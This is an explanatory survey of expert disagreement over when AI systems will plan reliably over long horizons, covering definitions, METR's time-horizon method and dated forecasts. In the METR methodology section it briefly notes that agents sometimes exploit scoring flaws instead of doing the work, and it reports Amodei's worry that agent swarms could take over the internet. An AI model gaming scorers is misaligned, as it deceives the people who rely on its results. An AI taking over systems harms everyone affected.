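# Expert disagreement over when AI systems will plan reliably over long horizons

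## What it means to plan reliably over a long horizon

Long-horizon planning is the ability to choose a long series of actions toward a goal and carry them out, such as moving a company's software from one programming language to another or taking a scientific study from a first idea to a finished paper. AI researchers and executives disagree about when AI systems will do this reliably. Some expect it by 2027 or 2028, while others hold that systems based on today's language models never will. The same result can be consistent with both views. For example, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called OpenAI's model impressive but still expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks". People in the debate disagree partly about facts concerning the technology and partly because they use the words "plan", "long", "reliable" and "system" in different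 senses, which can by itself move a forecast by years.

### How developers build and train agents

Developers train a large language model, which is a neural network, to predict the next piece of text, or token, over an enormous quantity of writing. They then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which a program can score quickly, such as a maths problem with a known answer or code that must pass tests. The model makes many attempts, the program scores each one, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, has pointed out that any task a program can grade can also become training material, so it is hard to write an automatic test that does not overstate how well a model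 will do in real work.

After such training, a model usually writes out a chain of thought, or intermediate reasoning, before it answers or acts. On its own it only produces text, so engineers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, ordinary software carries it out (searches the web, edits a file, runs a test) and returns the result as more text, and the model writes its next command. The software around the model, called the scaffold or harness, supplies the tools, runs the loop and controls how much of the run's history the model can read. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, a guide to the company's coding agent, describes the cycle as plan, implement, validate, repair.

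Access to the past matters because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of about 1,500 papers, distinguishes having a long context window from being able to do long tasks, which people often confuse. An agent with a short window can complete a very long task if its scaffold keeps summarising earlier steps, at some risk of losing a detail that a later step needs. A system with a huge window may still start every session with no memory of previous ones.

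### Planning and execution

In classical AI research, a planning problem consists of a known starting state, a set of actions with known effects, and a goal; the planner must find a sequence of actions guaranteed to reach the goal. Few real projects are specified this completely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser definition that fits agents better, in which planning is deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution is carrying them out.

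The distinction matters because a failed long task does not show whether the plan or its execution was at fault. Sinha and colleagues built a task that required no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99, told it which word to look up at every turn, and asked it to keep a running total. Qwen3-32B, an open model that answered without writing out any reasoning, was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns its chance of having made no mistake had dropped below 50%. Models that reasoned before answering got much further, and GPT-5 got through more than 2,100 lookups and additions in a single turn. These were 2025 models and their scores are of little interest now, but the experiment still shows that a system can fail even when given a perfect plan. Failure on a long task is therefore poor evidence of an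 inability to plan unless someone has ruled out bad execution.

Other researchers want a stricter definition. According to *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), a system plans only if it explicitly evaluates future outcomes, uses those evaluations to make its present choice, and avoids committing too early. By this definition, a system that picks each step because it looks good at that moment is not planning, however well it reasons about the step. An agent that writes a sensible to-do list and works through it has planned in the sense of Sinha and colleagues, but it may not have planned in the stricter sense, even if it finishes the project.

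Plans also differ in whether they change along the way. Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, write the difference down formally. Let $q$ be the user's request, $a_i$ the agent's $i$-th action, $o_i$ the result that comes back, and $\pi$ the model that does the choosing. A plan fixed in advance depends on the request alone:

$$(a_1, \dots, a_T) \sim \pi(q)$$

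An agent that works step by step chooses each action after reading every result so far:

$$a_t \sim \pi(q, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

A middle course is for the agent to write a full plan, run it, and call the model again only if some step $k$ fails. The new plan then uses everything up to $o_k$, the same information a step-by-step agent would have at that point. For example, to find out whether Google or Instagram's parent company has more employees, the agent plans to look up Google, look up Instagram, follow the link to its parent, and compare the two headcounts. It calls the model again only if a lookup returns nothing. On roughly 3,000 questions, most of them more complex than this one, this approach was as accurate as step-by-step planning and used a third to a half as many tokens.

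That result holds for well-defined questions over databases and documents, where a failed step produces a visible error. Over a month of work, an agent can go wrong in many ways that produce no error message. For example, it may build exactly what the plan calls for when the plan rests on a wrong guess about what the customer wanted. Chen and colleagues suggest that the right amount of replanning depends on how uncertain the environment is, but they concede that nobody has yet tested this cleanly. For the wider dispute, this means that a model's poor performance at writing a whole plan in one go is weak evidence about an agent that revises its plan as results come in. Similarly, an agent that runs the tests, reads the errors and repairs its code has shown that it can recover from mistakes, but this doesn't show that it can anticipate them.

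### What makes a task long

In Chen et al. and Sinha et al., a horizon is a number of steps. It can also be the time a skilled person needs for a task, as in METR's time horizon, the most quoted measure in the debate. Or it can be how long the AI system itself keeps running, which is what companies tend to advertise.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a time horizon does not measure how long an agent can act by itself, since agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than a person would. An agent can also run for a long time without producing good work. In an experiment at Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, hundreds of agents worked in parallel for close to a week on a web browser and wrote over a million lines of code. Fortune (2026) described such systems as buggy, incomplete and not ready for production. Lin,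 in *Towards self-driving codebases*, says the team expected imperfections and never meant outsiders to use the browser.

Measuring a task by human working time can overstate the planning horizon if the task consists of many short, independent ones. METR gives the example of a system that solves a thousand maths problems in a row, each of which would take a person an hour. It counts this as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could take one problem each and finish in about an hour. METR wants its tasks to be coherent units of work that nobody can trivially split into independent pieces. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed.

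Some arithmetic brings out why this matters for reliability. A system that solves each one-hour problem 99% of the time will get about 990 of the thousand right, and its ten failures do no harm to the rest. Now chain the thousand pieces together, so that every piece needs the one before it and any mistake left standing ruins the whole. The same 99% then gives roughly one chance in 23,000 of finishing. (Agents can notice and repair mistakes, so the true figure for a real project lies somewhere between.)

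METR's rule also reclassifies some well-known results. The running total that GPT-5 kept for 2,100 steps is long by step count, but ten clerks could each add up a tenth of the list and then combine their subtotals, so by METR's standard the task is barely long. The rule doesn't settle how much weight to put on "trivially". Cursor's agents divided the work on a browser among hundreds of workers, which suggests that the work was divisible. But something had to choose the divisions and make the parts fit together, and that is much of the difficulty of a large project.

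### What counts as reliable

Reliability here means the probability that a system completes a whole task correctly with no human help. The usual thresholds are 50%, 80% and 99%, at which a system fails one attempt in two, one in five and one in a hundred. Moving from the lowest threshold to the highest therefore means eliminating 49 of every 50 failures. A 50% agent can still be very useful where checking its work and trying again are easy. For work in which mistakes are serious and hard to spot, METR puts the success rate that would justify automation at 98% or more. Some fields aim far higher. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

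Claims about 99% reliability are also much harder to check. METR estimates that it would need around 300 highly varied tasks in each bracket of task length, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, so every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

An average success rate can also hide how consistent an agent is. When METR ran GPT-5 repeatedly on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Rabanser and colleagues measure an agent's consistency on task $t$ as $(2\hat p_t - 1)^2$, where $\hat p_t$ is the share of runs in which it succeeds. An agent that always succeeds at half of its tasks and always fails at the other half scores 1, while an agent with an even chance of succeeding at every task scores 0,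 although both have a success rate of 50%. Users can learn which tasks to give the consistent agent, but the erratic one is useful only to people who can run it several times and recognise a good answer. Rabanser and colleagues also count as part of reliability whether performance survives small changes in wording or surroundings, whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results, and how much damage its failures do.

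### One migration, several dates

Software migration, the rewriting of a working program in another language or framework, is a useful example of how these definitions differ, because agents did a lot of it in 2026. Suppose one engineer could move a company's program to a new language in a month, or 167 working hours by METR's count. Two researchers, Ruth and Omar, agree on everything measurable. In December 2026, both say that an agent completes such a migration unaided in half of its attempts and that the failure rate will halve every year from then on. (The figures are invented.) After $n$ years the failure rate is therefore $0.5^{\,n+1}$.

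Ruth calls a system reliable when it succeeds 80% of the time. The failure rate falls to 20% after about 1.3 years, so her date is the spring of 2028. Omar requires 99%, which takes about 5.6 years, so his date is the summer of 2032. They agree on all the facts about AI progress, and their dates are four years apart only because they require different success rates. Someone who required only 50% would say that AI systems were already reliable.

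They may also differ over what "complete" means. Cursor also set agents to migrate its own code from one web framework, Solid, to another, React. Over more than three weeks, the agents added 266,000 lines and deleted 193,000. The result passed the automated checks, but Cursor said it "still needs careful review". In old software, passing checks may not show that the work is sound. Osmani (2026) observes in *Brownfield Agentic Engineering* that important constraints on such systems lie outside the code, in institutional knowledge and other teams' expectations, so an unsupervised agent may produce something that runs but has the wrong design.

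Suppose Omar counts a migration as complete only when senior engineers accept the design, and today's success rate by that standard is 25%. Of every 100 attempts, 50 fail as before and another 25 run but have a design that the engineers reject. If both kinds of failure halve every year, his date slips by only seven months. If the design failures halve only every two years, because no program can score them and developers cannot train on them as easily, he has to wait about nine and a half years, until the middle of 2036. The disagreement is then empirical rather than verbal, because it depends on how fast AI systems improve at the work that programs cannot score, and here that difference in pace moves Omar's date by more than three years.

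What counts as reliable planning also depends on how much help the system gets. *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a workflow in which Claude, Anthropic's model, analyses the old program and draws up a plan, which a person must approve before any rewriting starts. A verification step then runs the old and new versions on identical inputs and compares the results. The year's largest success had similar support. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) recounts how Bun, a widely used toolkit for JavaScript programmers, moved from the language Zig to the language Rust, with a pre-release Claude model doing much of the work. (Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner.) The tokens would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. The new version has run inside Anthropic's coding product since June 2026, and Willison (2026) reports that barely anyone noticed the change.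 He also lists what the port relied on: a test suite with a million assertions, adversarial code review, and a policy of fixing the process that generated bad code instead of the code itself.

Ruth could fairly cite Bun as a long project that AI has already carried out. Omar could fairly reply that few projects start with a million ready-made checks and that engineers were on hand throughout. METR faces the same ambiguity when it imagines an AI with a three-year time horizon. Such a system might match a person who gets normal feedback from a manager, or it might do the job with no manager at all. METR's tasks involve no back-and-forth with a human, so its measurements don't show which is true.

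### The model alone or the whole system

"The system" can mean the bare model or the model together with its scaffold, tools and verifiers (programs or other models that check its work), and several arguments in the debate depend on which is meant. Performance sometimes differs greatly between the two, as it does on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the old material raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* then reported an even wider gap for the next model, with a best score of 62.7% using the standard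 harness and 99.9% using one with OpenAI's own memory features. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, now publishes both kinds of score. It treats one as a comparison of models on equal terms and the other as a measure of what a model can do with the equipment its maker designed for it.

The effect is less uniform on coding benchmarks. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with one scaffold and 34% with another. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found that, on a popular leaderboard, changing the scaffold around the same model shifted the score by a median of 15.6 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for changing the model inside the same scaffold. Some of that is noise, since repeat entries of the same pairing differed by a median of 5.4 points. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), however, ran three open models in three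 scaffolds on 642 tasks and found that the scaffold mainly changed the cost, with one model using twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another. These mixed results may be explained by a finding in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) that some benchmarks' model rankings survive a change of scaffold much better than others'. It recommends testing a model in several scaffolds for claims about the model, and treating the scaffold as part of what is measured for claims about a product.

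Forecasts should also specify whether they are about a language model or a larger system that contains one. "Language models cannot plan" and "AI will run month-long projects by 2028" could both be true, because the second may be about a system that doesn't rely on the language model to plan. Chen and colleagues describe a 2023 system of this kind, LLM+P, in which the language model only translates a problem into formal notation and a classical planning program finds the plan.

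Recent agents make the line harder to draw. When ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a place to run code, the model wrote its own planners and search programs for each game, including a maze solver that it later extended with rules for combat and for moving guards. ARC Prize counts this as the combined performance of the model and its tools. That measure is enough for a company that wants its software migrated, but someone who holds that a next-token predictor cannot plan has to decide whether a planner the predictor wrote during the game counts against the claim.

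## What researchers and executives have predicted

Almost nobody in this debate has predicted a date for reliable long-horizon planning. People instead forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI with the full range of human mental abilities, an automated researcher, or AI that could do any office job. All of these need long-horizon planning, but some need much more of it than others, so a date predicted for one doesn't apply to the others.

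Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has come closer than most to discussing planning by itself. ANI's *DeepMind CEO* (2026), a news agency report on a February summit in New Delhi, quotes him as saying that AI systems "can plan over the short term" but lack the human ability to plan over years. He did not separately predict when they would gain this ability.

### Forecasts for 2027 to 2029

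Here, "optimist" means someone who expects extensions of present methods to produce reliable long-horizon planning within a few years. An optimist in this sense may still think that outcome would be bad, and several of those below are frightened by it.

OpenAI has the most specific schedule. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). On 6 September, the company announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first goal and was making strong progress toward the second. It defines an intern as a system that handles clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take a skilled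 researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI set and defined the goal, took the measurements and judged the result itself.

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge how well its researchers' coding agents had handled real requests, and success rates generally rose between January and July. But over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Even if every task of that length had succeeded, the agents would have completed fewer than half of them unaided. OpenAI's intern can therefore match the company's announcement and still fall short of 50% reliability on one day's work. Researchers may sometimes have stepped in when the agent would have managed alone, so the agents' ability could be somewhat higher, and the figure averages over months in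 which the models improved.

OpenAI also reports that high-level planning, such as deciding what to work on next, made up a minimal share of the text its agents produced. That share is weak evidence about ability because it depends on what researchers choose to hand over. The report's most quoted number, 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work, calls for the same caution. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that it measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

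The 2028 goal is less clear. *Research acceleration* describes an automated researcher that works "under human supervision". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, seems to have something bigger in mind. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) reports his vision of "a whole research lab in a data center", made up of systems that work indefinitely and coherently, as people do. OpenAI could meet the first description years before it meets the second.

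The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, expects more and expects it sooner. In November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would choose automated researchers with no humans over the best human researchers in the world with no AI. They also put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 at 35–65%. Their forecast for the researcher assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Three months earlier the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given the same milestone even odds of arriving before 2029. (The date of 2034 for AGI that Kokotajlo gave in January, which Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*,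 was still reporting in October, is obsolete.)

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, forecasts what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes AI that outdoes Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work on its own for hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when needed. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said he was 90% confident that this would happen within ten years. He also had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to three years.

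Amodei attributed about five percentage points of his remaining doubt to events such as a war over Taiwan, and another five to tasks whose results are hard to verify. His first example of such a task was planning a mission to Mars. He expected AI to do software work from end to end within one or two years, because programs can check the results. Amodei, a leading optimist, was therefore least sure about long projects whose results can't be checked quickly, although he was still "almost certain" that a reliable path to them exists.

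Amodei's later statements are similar. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) called powerful AI likely if scaling laws, the measured tendency of models to become more capable with more computing power, held for another year or two. By September he was describing progress since the summer as "drastically faster", which he attributed mainly to AI helping to improve AI, and was asking the industry to slow down. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*, also reports his worry that within 6–12 months a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. This might not require planning over long horizons, since a swarm can do a great deal through many short tasks in parallel.

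Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg said on 25 November 2026 that "Minimal AGI" was more likely than not before 2028, and provisionally put the chance at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Legg uses the term for an agent that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can.

Hassabis, Legg's colleague, shortened his AGI forecast considerably during 2026. In January he told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that AGI was five to ten years away and would probably need one or two more big breakthroughs, in areas such as continual learning and long-term planning. By October he expected it in two to three years, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, who was reporting on a Wall Street Journal profile. The January range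 runs from 2031 to 2036 and the October one from late 2028 to late 2029, so they don't overlap.

The size of that shift is uncertain, because the profile gives his earlier estimate as three to five years, while Kanchwala notes that other outlets have reported different figures. The definition of AGI may also have changed slightly. In January Hassabis wanted AGI to include physical skills, such as an athlete's control of the body, while the October definition covers cognitive abilities. Both times, though, he set a very high standard for thinking, citing Einstein's discovery of general relativity as the example.

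### Longer dates, and statements without dates

Three people often quoted against short timelines do not claim that present methods are hopeless. All three made their best-known forecasts in 2025, before the agents of 2026 existed.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was still about a decade away. He meant an agent that a company could employ much as it employs a person, and he listed several things that current agents lacked, including the ability to remember what they were told. In February 2026 he wrote on X that coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically had worked since. This was a large change in his view of coding, but he didn't give a new date for AGI in that post.

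Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, told Patel in November 2025 that a system that learns as well as a human was 5 to 20 years away. Patel gave even odds, in his June 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, that by 2028 an AI could do his small business's taxes from beginning to end, including tracking down receipts across websites and emailing people for missing invoices. He thought this would take a competent manager a week. He gave the same odds that by 2032 an AI could learn on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar work.

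Architectural skeptics hold that the design or training of present language models prevents reliable long-horizon planning. They tend to make claims about what a kind of system can do, so many of their best-known statements don't predict a date. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is a partial exception. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), on his April talk, quotes him as saying that "at the very best" researchers might be convinced within five years that they are on a good path toward human intelligence, without having reached it. That implies no human-level AI before 2031. He argues that agents built on language models can't predict what their actions will do. In French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), from that summer, he grants that language models can write code but calls them "completely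 useless" for real signals such as video and industrial sensor data.

At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus, whose doubts about GPT-6 Astra concerned open-ended work, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. Marcus bet that by the end of 2027 AI would be able to do fewer than eight of ten listed tasks. One task was to reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, with little or no human involvement. Few predictions in the debate come as close to addressing long-horizon reliability. But the bet as a whole is a poor test of it, because other tasks include writing prize-worthy books and screenplays, and Marcus could win if AI failed at those.

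The remaining skeptics have different objections. Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, argued in a 2024 paper that language models can't plan by themselves, and proposed pairing them with external verifiers so that the combined system could. He could therefore accept a forecast of when such a system will plan reliably. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, objects to the way these models learn. Patel paraphrased Sutton's view to Amodei as saying that a system with the core of human learning wouldn't need specially built training environments to learn to use a spreadsheet.

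François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, said in 2024 that the industry's focus on language models had set AGI back by five to ten years, a claim Voss repeats. Yet in August 2025 he told Patel that his estimate of the time to AGI had dropped from about ten years to about five. That puts AGI around 2030, only a year or so later than Hassabis's range.

### What each milestone would require

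The table lists each dated forecast with the long-horizon work it would involve. Where a speaker gave a number of years, the table shows the corresponding calendar date.

| Who, and when | Milestone | Forecast | Long-horizon work it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Research intern | Met, by OpenAI's account | Well-defined tasks of up to a few days, with people directing |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | Goal for March 2028 | Research projects under human supervision |
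| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027, without a slowdown | A company's entire research programme, with no human researchers to catch mistakes |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Automation of all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | Every kind of office project, including those lasting years |
| Legg, November 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 | Projects that a typical person can manage |
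| Amodei, February 2026 | Country of geniuses | Even odds by early 2027 to early 2029 | Expert tasks lasting up to weeks, with questions allowed |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI | Late 2028 to late 2029 | Plans over years, and new scientific theories |
| Patel, June 2025 | A small business's taxes | Even odds by 2028 | About a week of connected office work |
| Patel, June 2025 | Learning on the job like a person | Even odds by 2032 | Months of accumulated experience in one job |
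| Karpathy, October 2025 | An agent that works like an employee | About 2035 | An open-ended job |
| Sutskever, November 2025 | A system that learns as well as a person | 2030 to 2045 | Whatever a person could learn to plan |
| LeCun, April 2026 | Human-level intelligence | Not before 2031 | Planning by predicting consequences, in the physical world too |

None of these milestones specifies a success rate. The required rate can shift a date by years, as it did for Ruth and Omar, so two people in the table could agree on a year and still expect systems that differ greatly in reliability. The Superhuman AI Researcher implicitly requires the most reliability, because a company that had dismissed its researchers would have nobody to notice that a three-month project had gone wrong in the first week. OpenAI's intern requires the least, because a person is there throughout.

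Some of these predictions only seem to conflict, because they are about different milestones. Karpathy told Patel to think of an agent as an employee or an intern, and said that was about ten years off. Eleven months later OpenAI announced that it had built its AI intern. Both can be right, since Karpathy's intern must learn a job and remember it, while OpenAI's carries out tasks that someone else has defined. The forecasts of Legg and Hassabis, who work at the same company, seem to be about a year apart. A gap is to be expected, because Legg is forecasting when AI will be able to do what ordinary people can do, and Hassabis when it will be able to do what Einstein did.

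Patel's date for a week of connected office work is 2028, in the middle of the optimists' range, although people usually count him among those with longer timelines. He expects learning on the job to come later, and he and Amodei disagree about when. In their February interview, Patel asked when an AI would be as good as a human video editor who had spent six months learning his tastes and his audience's. Amodei guessed one to three years, so early 2029 at the latest. Patel's even-odds date for that kind of learning is three years after that. Because they were talking about the same job, different definitions don't explain the gap.

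LeCun and Hassabis have quarreled in public, but both think that planning over long periods in the real world needs a world model, an internal model that predicts how a situation will change if a given action is taken. In his conversation with Kantrowitz, Hassabis gave the example of a person who spends four years on a degree to get a better job in ten. He rejects LeCun's view that language models are a dead end and is sure that large models of this general kind will be a key component of AGI, but in January he leaned toward thinking that they wouldn't be the only one. If the AGI Hassabis expects arrives in 2029 and contains a new kind of world model, LeCun will have been wrong about the date but could still claim to have been right about language models on their own.

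OpenAI and the AI Futures Project disagree by more than the difference between their dates for an automated AI researcher, which are March 2028 and 2027 respectively. OpenAI's researcher would work under human supervision, while the AI Futures Project's would be worth more to a company than the world's best human researchers. An outside group therefore expects a harder milestone sooner than the company building such systems aims to reach an easier one. This may be partly because Altman presented March 2028 as a goal, and a company has reasons to set goals that it can meet.

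LeCun's disagreement with the AI Futures Project also remains, because he claims that agents can't predict the results of their actions. Running a company's research for a year means choosing experiments by what they are likely to show, and if LeCun is right about systems built on language models, they will do that badly in 2027 or any other year. His complaints about physical skills, such as clearing a dinner table, don't bear on the project's forecast, which is about office work.

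### What the forecasters stand to gain

AI laboratories sell the technology whose progress they forecast. *Inside the cult of Anthropic* (d'Ancona, 2026) refers to the company's trillion-dollar stock market flotation, and a valuation that large makes sense only if AI soon does far more work than it does now. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year when Amodei spoke to Patel, from roughly $100 million in 2023 to $9–10 billion in 2025.

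Patel pressed Amodei on whether Anthropic behaves as though it believes its own forecast, given that it was buying less computing power than some competitors. Amodei replied that he was much surer of the technology than of how fast customers would pay for it, and that a company that bought enough computing power for a trillion dollars of revenue would go bankrupt if its timing was off by a year. This answer is coherent, but it also means that outsiders can infer little from the company's spending about how confident he is. Hassabis has made an argument like Patel's about a rival, asking Kantrowitz why a company that thought AGI was around the corner would bother with advertising.

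Commercial interest is a poor explanation for some of what the laboratories did in autumn 2026. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Amodei asked for a slowdown, as did Pachocki, who called for voluntary restraint and mandatory safety rules. A real slowdown would cost these companies money, though a cynic can answer that warnings about a product's power also advertise it, or that a company near the front loses little if everyone slows down together. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 assumes no such slowdown, so if one occurred, a missed date would reveal little about what the technology could have done. The project also has its own cause to promote, since it wants companies to pause and short timelines make that case more urgent.

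The skeptics also have a stake in the outcome. LeCun is executive chairman of AMI Labs, which raised over $1 billion in March 2026 to build world models and hopes to sell them for uses such as running power plants and pharmaceutical factories. If agents built on language models turn out to plan well, investors will have less reason to fund an alternative. Marcus's stake is mostly reputational, since he has argued for over a decade that statistical prediction alone won't produce real understanding.

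Neither LeCun nor Amodei seems to have adopted his view to suit his company. The Decoder reports that LeCun called language models a dead end while he was still chief AI scientist at Meta, whose strategy increasingly depended on them. Amodei traces his belief in scaling to a document he wrote in 2017, some years before Anthropic existed. Each built a company on what he already thought, which makes it unlikely that he is bluffing but doesn't show that he is right. The record of earlier forecasts is a better check. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that the heads of AI companies had been a little too optimistic, while nearly everyone else had expected too little.

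## Measuring the length of task an AI can finish

The optimists' main evidence is METR's chart of each leading model's time horizon against its release date. The points have risen so regularly that extending the trend gives a date by which an agent should be able to finish a month-long project. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that commentators have likened the chart to Moore's law, the repeated doubling of transistors on a chip, and that it helped build support for slowing AI development. Unlike a transistor count, which is a direct measurement, a time horizon is a statistical estimate from a particular set of tasks, so how far the trend can be trusted depends on METR's method.

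### How METR arrives at a time horizon

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, nearly all in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking which of four file names belongs to a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes one minute, and finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine. Working out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and writing a script to do it, takes just under an hour. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster. A program scores the result of every task.

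To measure how long the tasks take people, METR hired professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average and generally gave them the same instructions and tools as the agents. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times (for three attempts, the cube root of the three times multiplied together), so that one very slow person doesn't dominate the figure. Researchers estimated the length of the 21 tasks that had no human timings.

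Agents then attempt every task several times, about eight in the original study and six in more recent ones. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure, and for tasks with graded scores, METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance. Reviewers also look for cheating, because agents sometimes exploit a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the work.

This gives METR a human time $t$ for each task and a record of how often each agent succeeded at it. For each agent it fits a curve to the probability of success, $p$:

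$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The fit chooses two numbers, $h$ and $\beta$. When a task's length $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and $\sigma(0)$ is one half, so $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon. The other number, $\beta$, says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting $p$ to 0.8 and solving for $t$, with natural logarithms, gives the 80% horizon:

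$$h_{80} = h\,e^{-(\ln 4)/\beta}$$

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the ratio is five, $\beta$ is about 0.86. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours then has roughly a 64% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 36% chance of completing a four-hour one.

Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, it assumes that each doubling of task length lowers the agent's odds of success by the same proportion, whether from one minute to two or from ten hours to twenty. This may not be true. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied the method to a well-known collection of mathematical programming puzzles, describes the curve as a convenient form, not an explanation of how a model's reasoning breaks down. An alternative curve, in which the chance of success decays exponentially with the time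 a human needs, produced much the same ranking of the models.

The method also doesn't separate planning from execution. An agent that finishes longer tasks gets a longer horizon, whether or not its planning has improved. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. In 12 of the GPT-4 failures and two of the o1 failures, the agent had kept repeating an action that didn't work. They attributed four of the GPT-4 failures and six of the o1 failures to poor planning or a poor choice of tools. The counts aren't strictly comparable, because o1 was failing at harder tasks. Agents had become better at trying something else when stuck, but these counts give little sign that they had become better at planning.

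### The trend since 2019

METR's last step is to plot the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line, which implies a constant doubling time. In the original study, the horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, an increase of nearly twelve doublings. The fitted doubling time was about seven months (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days). Kwa and colleagues extended the line and projected that the horizon would pass a month of human work (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

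The next version, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and found faster growth among recent models. The doubling time was still about seven months over the whole period since 2019, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. People quote all of these figures for what they call the same chart. For example, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that the original plot showed a doubling every four months, which is closer to the later estimate for models since 2023.

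The table gives METR's estimates for some of the models it measured with version 1.1.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
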